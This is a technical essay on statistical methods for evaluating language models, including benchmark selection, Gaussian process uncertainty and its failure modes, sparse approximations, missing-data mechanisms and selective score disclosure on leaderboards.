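*Mutual information* measures how much the selected scores reveal about the rest. It depends on the proportion by which uncertainty shrinks, so halving a tiny variance counts as much as halving a large one, even though only halving the large one reduces prediction error much. Maximizing it first selects the benchmark that all the others together predict best.

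*Explained variance* adds up, over all benchmarks, the share of variance that the selection explains:

explained variance = Σ (1 − residual variance of benchmark b)

A selected benchmark has zero residual variance. If the correlations are exact, the selection that explains the most variance also predicts the remaining scores with the smallest average squared error.

*Facility location* is a simpler version that Smola adopted from Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. It gives each benchmark credit only for its correlation with the single most similar benchmark in the selection:

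facility location = Σ max r(b, c)

The sum runs over all benchmarks b and the maximum over selected benchmarks c, and negative correlations count as zero. The name comes from the problem of choosing sites for a few warehouses so that every customer is near one.

Smola illustrates the difference with seven benchmarks: three nearly identical chemistry subjects, two other benchmarks weakly correlated with chemistry, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier unrelated to the rest. For a numerical example, we assume that the chemistry subjects correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.2 with the two other benchmarks, which correlate at 0.3 with each other. We also assume that the noisy average correlates at 0.79 with each of the two benchmarks it averages and at 0.24 with chemistry.

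After one chemistry subject has been run, the candidates compare as follows:

| Next benchmark | Its own remaining variance | Variance removed across all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One of the two other benchmarks | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| Their noisy average | 0.94 | 2.11 |
| A second chemistry subject | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Entropy selects the outlier because its score is the most uncertain, but running the outlier gives no information about the other scores. Although the noisy average is slightly less uncertain, running it removes more than twice as much variance because it also helps predict the two benchmarks it averages. Explained variance and facility location both select the noisy average.

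In Smola's example, selecting by mutual information picks the noisy average first and a second chemistry subject third. The third chemistry subject predicts the second well, but the first has already covered it. The outlier would still be the right choice for someone who needs its score, since no other benchmark can substitute for it.

### The test on eleven score matrices

Smola compared the four measures on eleven score matrices. He repeatedly divided the models into ten groups, used nine groups to estimate the correlations and choose benchmarks, then predicted the remaining scores of the models in the tenth. He also tested three simpler rules, including random selection. The table gives the average R² after choosing five benchmarks from each of his four main matrices.

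| Matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress snapshot | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Selecting three, five or ten benchmarks across the eleven matrices gave 32 comparisons. Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of them and never significantly worse, and the counts against entropy were the same. Facility location was significantly worse than explained variance in six, but by at most 0.005 in R². Some of the matrices share benchmarks, so these are not 32 independent tests. The results are still good evidence for choosing benchmarks by how well they predict the others.

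The pooled leaderboards contain a real case like the noisy average. The first choice under mutual information was usually the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The estimated correlations implied that the other benchmarks could explain 95% of this score's variance, but the score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. The first choice under explained variance was usually MMLU's astronomy subject, which alone predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of 0.53.

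An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when only a few benchmarks were chosen. But every benchmark has the same entropy at the first step, so rounding errors determined which one the program picked. Mutual information lost its advantage once Smola used a sensible rule to break ties.

Careful selection helps less as the number of benchmarks grows. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 in R² with one benchmark, but by a statistically insignificant 0.023 with five. On the BenchPress snapshot, no method was significantly better than random for any number of benchmarks, because the correlations were too poorly estimated to identify good choices.

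Zeng and Papailiopoulos appear to find the opposite on their larger version of that matrix. They added benchmarks one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced BenchPress's error. The five they chose were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set gave 4.55 points, and both did much better than random choices. The best of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap candidates gave 4.47 points, so choosing one at a time lost little accuracy.

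But they chose and tested these sets on the same scores, so the comparison is biased towards the chosen sets over random ones. They also counted the scores on the chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. Choosing a widely reported benchmark therefore lowers the median error partly by adding many zeros, while a randomly chosen benchmark may add few because few models have taken it. They acknowledge that these errors are not estimates for new models. Smola's test on held-out models is better evidence of whether selection helps, and it gives little reason to trust any fixed list derived from such a sparse table.

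Choosing the most uncertain scores worked for Zhao and colleagues partly because they could pick individual cells for any of the 108 models, and each new score improved the estimates of both the model's factors and the dataset's factors. Their factor model also gives every cell the same noise variance, so a large standard deviation indicates poorly known factors, which affect many other predictions. An outlier benchmark's score, by contrast, is uncertain mainly because no other benchmark predicts it. They compared their rule only with random selection and with an ideal rule that knew the actual errors, so a rule that picked cells by how much they help predict the others might have done better still.

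### Costs and priorities

Benchmarks differ greatly in how much they cost to run, so it is natural to divide each one's expected benefit by its cost. On MMLU, where subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, Smola allowed a budget of 1% of all questions. Facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when it accounted for subject size and 0.373 when it did not, while random selection reached 0.707. Without the adjustment, facility location did worse than random selection because its first choices were large subjects that used up the budget.

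The number of test items in a benchmark can be a poor measure of the computation needed to run it. On HELM Lite, a collection of language tests, it had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the amount of text the models had to process. Each benchmark also takes time to set up, which favours running a few large ones over many small ones.

The selection process also has to include the right benchmarks as prediction targets. When Smola left one type of text-embedding task out of the process, facility location predicted that type no better than random selection, with an R² of 0.668 against 0.676. Counting those tasks as targets raised R² to 0.707, even though none of them could be selected. Someone who cares most about a few benchmarks should therefore give them more weight, which is easy because explained variance and facility location are both sums over benchmarks.

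### Choosing individual questions

Evaluators can also select individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Yao and colleagues collected 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and tested 18 models on them. They represented each prompt and its answer as a text embedding, then used facility location to choose 70 to 200 prompts that covered the collection. This method estimated the models' overall scores more accurately than twelve others.

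The method can choose prompts without earlier models' answers, so it suits a new benchmark. The researchers did use 12 models' scores to tune how many similar prompts each chosen prompt could cover, so the method is not entirely independent of earlier results. The estimates are better suited to overall averages than to individual benchmarks, because 70 prompts from 35 benchmarks average only two per benchmark, and errors on different benchmarks can cancel in the overall score.

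In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) choose prompts one at a time, with a different set for each model. They use a *neural process*, a neural network trained to take a model's results on some prompts and return a distribution for its results on the others, much as a Gaussian process does. Its uncertainty can depend on the results so far, unlike that of the Gaussian formula with fixed correlations, so there is a reason to wait for each result before choosing the next prompt.

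Li and colleagues tried picking the prompt with the most uncertain result, picking the one expected to reveal most about the model's overall pattern of results, and training a selection policy by reinforcement learning. The policy's reward was the improvement in predictions for the prompts not yet run, which is similar to explained variance. They report that this policy performed best and used the fewest prompts.

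Neither kind of selection is random, so the usual intervals for a test score do not apply to the chosen prompts. If a method favours hard prompts, for example, their average score will be too low however many it chooses. CollabEval avoids this problem by correcting its predictions with a random sample. An evaluator can also choose most prompts for how informative they are and pick the rest at random to check the resulting estimate.

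## When the model behind the error bar is wrong

A Gaussian process's error bars assume that its kernel and hyperparameters are correct. If they are wrong, an interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. METR's bootstrap intervals similarly did not account for its regularization mistake. The same problem arises when benchmark predictors use estimated correlations as if they were exact. Researchers can often detect such errors with a large data set, but may not be able to with only a handful of readings.

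### A length scale fitted to a few readings

The worked example had readings of 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.2 at x = 1, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The table shows the results at x = 4 for three length scales. The last column gives the posterior probability of each length scale if all three were equally likely beforehand.

| Length scale | Estimate at x = 4 | Standard deviation | Log marginal likelihood | Posterior probability |
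|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −2.48 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 | −1.92 | 36% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.39 | −1.75 | 43% |

The readings are only about twice as probable under a length scale of 10 as under a length scale of 1, which is very weak evidence for the longer one. But a researcher who keeps only the best of the three length scales gets an error bar of 0.39 instead of 1.00.

Averaging over the three length scales gives an estimate of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.80. The variance is 0.64, of which 0.50 is the average posterior variance and 0.14 is the variance of the three estimates. The answer still depends on the prior over length scales. If we add length scales of 100 and 1,000, again with equal probabilities, the standard deviation falls to 0.63.

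Maximization can fail much more badly when the readings have no noise. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that if every reading differs from the prior mean by the same amount, the fitted length scale is infinite and the posterior variance is zero everywhere. Two readings are enough. The main proof covers Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions than the squared exponential does, and another theorem covers the squared exponential in one dimension. Equal readings are not unusual in evaluation. For example, an agent that fails every long task gets the same score on each.

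Readings that are almost equal give a finite length scale, but small changes in them can change the error bar greatly. Suppose we fix the signal variance at 1 and take two exact readings one unit apart. If they are 1.00 and 1.10, the fitted length scale is about 10 and the standard deviation at x = 4 is 0.08. If they are 1.00 and 1.01, the length scale is about 100 and the standard deviation is below 0.001. Karvonen and Oates use "ill-posed" to mean this sensitivity.

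Karvonen and Oates show that several obvious remedies still give an infinite length scale for such data: also fitting the signal variance, fitting a parametric mean function, and choosing the length scale by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each reading against a prediction from the others.

The posterior variance can't be zero if the model assumes some noise. With a signal variance of 1, n readings and a noise variance of τ², the posterior variance at an infinite length scale is τ²/(τ² + n). In the worked example this is 0.1/2.1, which gives the standard deviation of 0.22 reported earlier. But the fitted length scale can still become infinite. Karvonen and Oates found that this happened in a numerical test with three readings once the assumed noise was large enough, and that less noise was needed when the readings were closer to constant. That makes sense, because any data could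 come from a constant function if the noise is large enough.

A prior that gives very long length scales little probability guarantees a finite estimate of the length scale. Karvonen and Oates consider this rather arbitrary because the prior then determines the answer. That is a fair objection to using one default prior in all software, but with only a handful of readings, something other than the data has to determine the length scale. A researcher who has probed many similar concepts could base the prior on the length scales that fitted those. Reporting the error bar for several length scales also helps. If the error bar changes a lot while the marginal likelihood barely changes, the data have not determined the error bar.

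### Functions rougher than the prior allows

The squared exponential kernel assumes that a function has derivatives of every order. A concept that switches on abruptly as an activation changes is rougher than that. Matérn kernels let the researcher choose how many derivatives exist. The version that allows only one is

k(a, b) = v² (1 + √3 |a − b|/ℓ) exp(−√3 |a − b|/ℓ)

With a length scale of 1, this kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.47 halfway between the two readings in the worked example, compared with 0.30 for the squared exponential. The rougher kernel gives a larger value because it allows the function to vary more between readings.

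A credible set is a set with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%. Statisticians have studied its coverage, which is how often it contains a fixed true function over repeated data sets. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) summarizes the earlier theorems. Credible sets typically have good coverage if the prior is rougher than the true function, but if the prior is smoother, they can be far too small and have zero coverage. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that coverage can tend to zero even in the Gaussian white noise model, an idealized version of regression with a reading at every input.

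Splitting the function into wiggles, from coarse to fine, shows the mechanism. A smooth prior gives the amplitudes of finer wiggles smaller standard deviations. Suppose one wiggle has a true amplitude of 0.5, and we measure it with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| Prior standard deviation of the wiggle | Average estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
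| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 95% |

The prior in the first row shrinks the wiggle by half, as if that half were noise, and also gives the narrowest interval. With 25 times as much data, coverage for this wiggle would rise to 84%, but the data would also reveal finer wiggles, which the prior would shrink in the same way. So more data might not restore coverage for the whole function.

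Assuming too much roughness is safer than assuming too little, but it makes the error bars wider than necessary. Even without the wiggle, the prior in the last row would leave a standard deviation of 0.10. In the white noise model, a prior only slightly rougher than the truth gives good coverage without much excess width.

Researchers don't know how rough the true function is, and if they estimate the roughness from the data, coverage can hold only for some true functions. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015), a published comment on the paper by Szabó and colleagues, explains that this restriction is unavoidable. A function might be smooth apart from fine wiggles that are just too small to detect. The data then look smooth, so the fitted prior is smooth and the interval is too narrow to allow for the wiggles. A second comment with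 the same title describes enlarging the credible set by a chosen factor as a remedy. The right factor depends on how far the true function might depart from the prior, so researchers still have to make an assumption about functions that the data can't rule out.

A good estimate doesn't guarantee a good error bar either. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, point out that with a suitable length scale, the posterior from a squared exponential prior concentrates around the true function at nearly the best possible rate. But coverage also depends on whether the error bar is wide enough for the error that remains.

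The theorems about coverage tending to zero describe what happens as data accumulate, so they don't give the coverage for ten labels. The practical lesson for sparse data is to prefer the rougher of two plausible kernels when a missed error would have serious consequences.

### Readings that contradict the model

As the worked example showed, contradictory readings don't widen the error bars if the hyperparameters are fixed. The following quantity measures how surprising the readings are:

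q = yᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

If the model is right, q averages n over repeated data sets. For the readings 1.0 and 1.2, q is 1.46, and for 1.0 and −1.2 it is 4.92. A correct model with two readings would produce a q of at least 4.92 about 9% of the time, so even the second pair is only weak evidence that the kernel is wrong.

A *Student t process* uses q to adjust the error bars. It treats the overall scale of the signal and noise as unknown, which gives the readings a joint distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The estimates stay the same, but every posterior variance is multiplied by

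(ν − 2 + q) / (ν − 2 + n)

The researcher chooses ν, which must be above 2. Smaller values make the tails heavier and the adjustment stronger. With ν = 4, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 is 0.27 for the consistent readings and 0.39 for the contradictory ones, instead of 0.30 for both. The same factor applies at every input, so the error bar at x = 4 also grows, from 0.93 to 1.31, even though the contradiction is between x = 0 and x = 1. A Student t process can therefore show that the readings vary more than expected, but not where the kernel fails.

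Heavy-tailed noise helps when most readings are good but a few are badly off. In a score matrix, for example, one laboratory may have used unusual testing software. Gaussian noise makes a very large error almost impossible, so one bad score can pull the estimate far from the others. Student t noise allows occasional large errors and gives less weight to a reading that disagrees strongly with its neighbours. This works best when several good readings surround the bad one. With only two contradictory readings, the data don't show which is wrong, and the posterior may have two peaks. The posterior also has no exact formula, so researchers have to sample or approximate it.

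### Distances between activations

Distance-based kernels can fail in activation space because random points in many dimensions are almost equally far apart. Suppose an activation's d components are independent normal variables with variance 1. The typical distance between two activations is then √(2d), with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2d). With 1,000 components, the typical distance is about 45, and most distances are within about 4% of it.

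A squared exponential kernel then gives nearly every pair the same correlation. With a length scale of 45, the correlation is between 0.58 and 0.63 for about 95% of pairs. Given ten labelled activations with a noise variance of 0.1, almost any new activation gets a standard deviation of about 0.66. With a length scale of 10, the typical correlation is below 0.0001, so almost any new activation gets the full prior standard deviation of 1. In both cases the error bar barely distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

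Distances between real activations are more spread out because the activations' components are correlated and most of the variation is in fewer directions. Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions before fitting their curves, which also spreads the distances out. But even with 64 independent components of equal variance, the relative standard deviation of the distances is only 9%. After the reduction, the error bar also can't reflect anything unusual in the discarded directions. The cosine kernel compares directions instead of distances, but it ignores almost all information about an activation's length.

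A simple check is to plot the kernel correlations between labelled activations and some new ones. If they are all about the same, the width of the error bar is not evidence of how closely a new activation resembles the labelled ones.

### Kernels learned by a neural network

In *deep kernel learning*, researchers train a neural network to turn inputs into a few features, then apply an ordinary kernel to those features. They choose the network's weights by maximizing the marginal likelihood, as they would a length scale. The network can learn which differences between inputs matter, but it can also place an unfamiliar input next to a familiar one. The Gaussian process then gives the unfamiliar input a narrow error bar.

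Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that maximizing the marginal likelihood can encourage this. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 readings, an ordinary Gaussian process fitted well, but a deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly and did worse than the same network trained without a Gaussian process. The deep kernel's plotted correlations were close to 1 across the whole input range. They relate this to *feature collapse*, a term from van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) for a network squeezing its inputs onto a low-dimensional surface.

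In another experiment, Ober and colleagues predicted people's ages from photographs of faces. Doubling the batch size, the number of pictures per training step, from 100 to 200 raised the training objective, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, from 1.03 to 1.43. But the log likelihood of new pictures fell from −4.74 to −10.43, and the model's stated uncertainty became much less accurate. They conclude that the randomness of small batches had limited overfitting.

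Their explanation starts from an exact result. Optimizing the signal variance makes the data-fit term in the log marginal likelihood equal −n/2 for every kernel. Any difference in that likelihood between two fitted kernels must therefore come from the complexity term, which favours strongly correlated inputs.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the optimal signal variance depends on how well the kernel fits the data. That variance enters the complexity term, so the data still influence the choice of kernel. Otherwise, they argue, fitting an ordinary Gaussian process would always produce enormous length scales and nearly straight lines.

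The readings 1.0 and −1.2 support this objection. Suppose we fit the signal variance and hold the noise variance at a tenth of it. The fitted signal variance is then 12.1 for an infinite length scale and 1.1 for a length scale near zero. The readings are about 4.5 times less probable with the infinite length scale, even though the data-fit term is −1 in both cases.

The objection weakens the explanation, but the experimental results still stand. A network with many weights can separate the training inputs that need different outputs while placing most other inputs close together, so it can fit the data and keep the complexity penalty low. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that do worse on new data. They suggest training the network first and then freezing it, or scoring a model by how well one part of the data predicts the rest, which they report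 helps especially with small data sets.

Ober and colleagues found that another remedy, averaging over the network's weights, removed the overfitting on the one-dimensional problem. On the face photographs, an approximate version raised the log likelihood of new pictures to 0.42. A network without a Gaussian process reached 0.39 with the same averaging, so most of the improvement there came from the averaging.

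A Gaussian process probe avoids this training problem because it uses a frozen network, but it can't recover distinctions that the network has discarded. If the network gives a photograph and a sketch almost the same activation, the probe will be equally confident about both. Piratla and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy over combinations of attributes does train a small network to compute the kernel's inputs, so it could overfit as Ober and colleagues describe.

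### Approximations for large data sets

The exact calculation takes about n³ steps for n activations, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of them. Sparse approximations take about nM² steps because they summarize the function by its values at M chosen points, called *inducing inputs*. Two well-known versions are FITC (fully independent training conditional) and VFE (variational free energy).

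FITC and VFE treat the information lost in the summary differently. Let λ be the part of the prior variance at a training input that the inducing values leave unexplained. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) explains that FITC's predictive formula adds λ to the noise variance τ² at each training input, while VFE's uses τ² alone. According to the paper, this makes FITC's predictive distribution more accurate.

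The two-reading example illustrates the difference if we put a single inducing input at x = 0 and keep the original hyperparameters.

| Method | Standard deviation at x = 0 | Standard deviation at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| FITC | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| VFE | 0.26 | 0.81 |

VFE is overconfident at x = 0 because it treats the reading at x = 1 as more informative about f(0) than it is. Both methods are far too uncertain at x = 1, where there is no inducing input.

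The comparison changes when the researcher also fits the hyperparameters and the positions of the inducing inputs. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) shows that FITC then tends to underestimate the noise variance. The extra term λ can account for readings far from the curve, so the fit can reduce τ² without a penalty. On 100 readings, the exact method estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274, while the best FITC fit found with eight inducing inputs estimated almost zero. VFE tends to overestimate the noise variance, because it must treat variation outside its M-dimensional summary as noise.

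These biases matter when deciding whether to collect more data. A noise estimate that is too low makes the remaining uncertainty look reducible when much of it isn't, and a researcher may stop collecting data too early if the estimate is too high. Bauer and colleagues warn that active learning, which chooses new observations by distinguishing noise from reducible uncertainty, will fail with FITC's noise estimate. The problem was easy to overlook in their example because FITC's curve looked sensible and the readings were well within its error bars.

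Adding inducing inputs never makes VFE's approximation worse. FITC can waste them by placing several at the same position. Bauer and colleagues started both methods at the exact solution, with an inducing input at each of 100 readings. VFE stayed there, but FITC moved to a solution that scored higher on its own criterion. VFE therefore seems the better default for fitting hyperparameters. A researcher can also run the exact method on a random subset of a few thousand activations and compare its noise estimate with the approximation's.

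### Correlations estimated from a few shared models

As the previous section showed, a known benchmark that correlates at 0.9 with the missing one leaves a residual standard deviation of 0.44. But if that correlation is estimated from only eight models with scores on both benchmarks, its 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.98, so the residual standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.85.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the model scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on the known benchmark. The last column gives the half-width of the 95% prediction interval from ordinary regression. If scores are normally distributed, this interval accounts for the error in the fitted line and its residual variance.

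| Models with both scores | 95% interval for the correlation | Implied residual standard deviation | Half-width for the missing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.19 to 0.85 | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 10.2 points |
| 80 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.36 to 0.53 | 8.9 points |
| Correlation known exactly | 0.9 | 0.44 | 8.5 points |

With eight models, treating the correlation as exact makes the interval almost 40% too narrow. Such small overlaps are common in the BenchPress matrix.

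Choosing the benchmark with the highest estimated correlation makes the problem worse. Suppose that each of 20 benchmarks has a true correlation of 0.6 with the missing one, and each estimate comes from eight models. If the estimation errors are independent, there is a more than 50% chance that at least one estimated correlation will be above 0.9. The regression interval in the table doesn't account for this selection.

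Smola measured the combined effect by comparing the R² implied by the estimated correlations with the R² on held-out models. The next table shows the results for five benchmarks chosen by explained variance. Part of the shortfall is because held-out models lack scores on some of the chosen benchmarks. The rest comes mainly from errors in the correlations, along with chance differences between groups of models.

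| Matrix | Implied R² | Actual R² | Shortfall from missing scores | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.709 | 0.593 | 0.103 | 0.013 |
| BenchPress snapshot | 0.756 | −0.085 | 0.185 | 0.657 |

The pooled leaderboards have about as many empty cells as the BenchPress snapshot, but their correlations were accurate enough to predict the average error after accounting for the missing scores. So the share of filled cells alone doesn't show whether to trust the error bars.

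On the BenchPress snapshot, the estimated correlations imply an average error variance of 0.43 after the same allowance, but the actual variance was 1.09. If the errors were normally distributed, 95% intervals based on the implied variance would contain the true score only about 78% of the time.

Smola also changed how he estimated the correlations. The following results are for five benchmarks chosen by facility location on the BenchPress snapshot.

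| Estimate of the correlations | Actual R² |
|---|---|
| Expectation maximisation (EM), default | 0.053 |
| EM, stopped earlier | 0.210 |
| EM, run closer to convergence | −0.137 |
| EM, then 30% shrinkage | 0.153 |
| Separate estimate for each pair of benchmarks | 0.291 |

Running EM for longer gave worse predictions, even though each round fits the known scores at least as well as the one before. Similarly, the length scale that best fits a few readings can predict new ones poorly. However, none of the alternatives differed significantly from the default, so the table is better evidence that the correlations are unstable than that any particular method is best.

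*Shrinkage* multiplies every correlation between different benchmarks by a factor below 1. With 30% shrinkage, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.63 and the residual standard deviation rises from 0.44 to 0.78. The error bar widens, and the estimate moves towards the benchmark's average. On the complete MMLU matrix, where thousands of models determine each correlation, the same shrinkage lowered R² from 0.919 to 0.882.

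## When scores are missing for a reason or the new model is unlike the old ones

All the imputation methods learn from filled cells and assume that the empty ones follow the same pattern. Even with better correlation estimates, this assumption fails if laboratories leave out their bad results, or if a new model is much stronger than any model in the table. Intervals can then do well in every test on known scores and still miss most of the unknown ones.

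### Three reasons for an empty cell

Donald Rubin, the statistician behind multiple imputation, distinguished three kinds of missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on.

| Kind | The chance of an empty cell depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | No score, known or unknown | An evaluator draws cells by lot and runs only those |
| Missing at random | Known values only | A laboratory runs an expensive test only on models that did well on a cheap one, and publishes all the results |
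| Missing not at random | The missing score itself, even after accounting for the known values | A laboratory runs a test and publishes the result only if it is good |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strict rule. It means that the known values account for the pattern of gaps, so a correct model that uses those values can ignore why the gaps exist. Whether scores are missing at random therefore depends on which values are known. If the laboratory in the second row kept its cheap test results secret, its gaps would no longer be missing at random.

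Missing answers are easy to misclassify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as causes of answers missing completely at random. That seems right for rate limits, but a model refuses because of the question's content. If a test includes questions about dangerous chemistry, a model's refusals will be concentrated there, and its average on the remaining questions will cover a different mix of topics from the full test.

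A small overall share of missing data can also hide a large gap for one model. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, is missing only 1.15% of its outputs. But GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its 18 models, is missing 77 of 270 workplace-chat outputs, including every output for six of the 27 scenarios. Rescoring with only the complete scenarios left both ends of the ranking unchanged and moved seven models in the middle, all within their stated rank intervals. This check handles gaps that depend on the scenario. It would not help if calls had failed because a model was repeating itself endlessly, since the missing outputs would then be the most repetitive.

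How researchers treat missing answers can change an estimate by more than its stated uncertainty. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether language models can report on interventions in their own computation by comparing their reports after real and sham interventions. The measure was d′, which is zero when the reports do not distinguish the two. Leaving out unreadable answers gave a d′ of 0.022 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.046), while counting them as no evidence gave −0.061 (−0.103 to −0.022).

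These two intervals come from the same trials and don't overlap. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost 6.7 percentage points more of its answers after real interventions than after sham ones, and its d′ fell by 0.250 under the second rule. Gemma-2-9B had slightly fewer unreadable answers after real interventions, and its d′ did not change. The paper treats neither overall estimate as evidence of an effect in either direction. That is sensible, because each interval depends on its rule for missing answers being correct, just as METR's intervals depended on their rule for cheating.

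### When laboratories publish only good scores

Suppose true scores on a benchmark are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and laboratories publish only scores above 60. The upper half of a normal distribution has a mean 0.80 standard deviations above the centre and a standard deviation 0.60 times the original, so published scores average 68 with a standard deviation of 6. Unpublished scores average 52. A nominal 95% interval based on the published scores runs from 56 to 80 and contains only about 30% of the unpublished ones.

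Scores on a related benchmark can help, depending on why scores are missing. The next table covers a hypothetical case where every model has a published score on a second benchmark, which correlates at 0.9 with the first across all models. It compares intervals from the published average with intervals from a regression on the second benchmark, both based on many models.

| Laboratories publish a score if the model is | Method | Coverage of published scores | Coverage of unpublished scores |
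|---|---|---|---|
| Above average on this benchmark | Published average | 95% | 30% |
| Above average on this benchmark | Regression | 95% | 63% |
| Above average on the second benchmark | Published average | 95% | 49% |
| Above average on the second benchmark | Regression | 95% | 95% |

In the last two rows the scores are missing at random, and regression corrects the problem completely. It extends a straight line to weak models with no published scores, so the correction also requires the relationship to be linear for those models.

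In the first two rows, selection changes the regression itself. A model one standard deviation below average on the second benchmark should score about 51 on the first, but the few such models with published results all scored above 60, and they raise the fitted line to 56 at that point. Selection also makes the scatter around the line look smaller, 3.8 points instead of 4.4.

Coverage of the published scores is 95% in every row, so all four intervals would pass a test that hides published scores and predicts them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress this way, so their median error of 4.6 points applies to the kind of scores that people choose to publish. Conformal prediction, which the next section explains, has the same limitation if it sets its interval widths from published scores.

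Researchers can't tell from the published scores how much lower the unpublished ones are, but they can test how much the difference affects their conclusions. After filling in the missing scores by multiple imputation, they can subtract a fixed number of points from each imputed score and repeat the analysis with several such numbers. If half of a model's 20 scores are missing, subtracting 5 points from each imputed score lowers the model's average by 2.5 points. If two models change places after such a shift, their order depends on an assumption about the unpublished scores. Running a few of the missing evaluations, chosen at random, would provide evidence of how much lower those scores are.

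### Evidence of selective disclosure

Model providers can choose which scores to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos are inconsistent about where their scores came from. In the text, they write that roughly half came from outside the model's own provider, but in a figure caption they write that about four in five came from the provider's own materials. When sources disagreed, they used the number in the release post rather than the one from a leaderboard. They warn that providers' scores may be optimistic, and that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented in their table.

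The most detailed evidence of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 and 10 from Google. The paper discloses that several members of the team had submitted models to the leaderboard for Cohere, a competitor of those companies.

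The team could not see the scores of other companies' private versions, so it ran its own experiment by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The stated intervals extend about 21 points on either side of each score. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary.

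The calculation below uses the same standard deviation to show how choosing the best score affects the published interval. It assumes that all the versions are equally good and that their errors are independent.

| Identical versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 6 points | 95% |
| 10 | 17 points | 78% |
| 27 | 22 points | 50% |

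Real versions differ in quality, and a company that releases the best of them has improved its product. Only the part of the score advantage that comes from chance is spurious. That part shrinks as the chosen version collects new votes, and halves once it has as many new votes as old ones. Singh and colleagues simulated versions with different true abilities, so their simulated gain includes both real improvement and chance. They also report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Their evidence that selection took place is much stronger than their estimate of how much it raised scores.

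Missing comparisons also affect the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models and had not notified the models' providers. The statistical model can compare two models that were never paired, but only through chains of other comparisons, and it assumes that those comparisons are a fair sample.

### Labels from clear cases

A similar problem arises when researchers train probes only on clear examples. For example, five people might label each input, and the researchers might keep only the inputs on which all five agree. This removes mislabelled examples but also evidence that the concept is fuzzy.

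The experiment with Gaussian process probes includes an olive, which roughly 60% of people call a fruit. Five independent labellers all say yes with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, and all say no with probability 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. A filter that keeps only unanimous labels therefore keeps the olive 9% of the time, and 88% of the labels it keeps are positive. If enough such labels come from olives and similar inputs, the probe's estimate approaches 0.88 instead of 0.60, and its interval narrows around the wrong value. A test set filtered the same way would also give 0.88, so it would not reveal the error.

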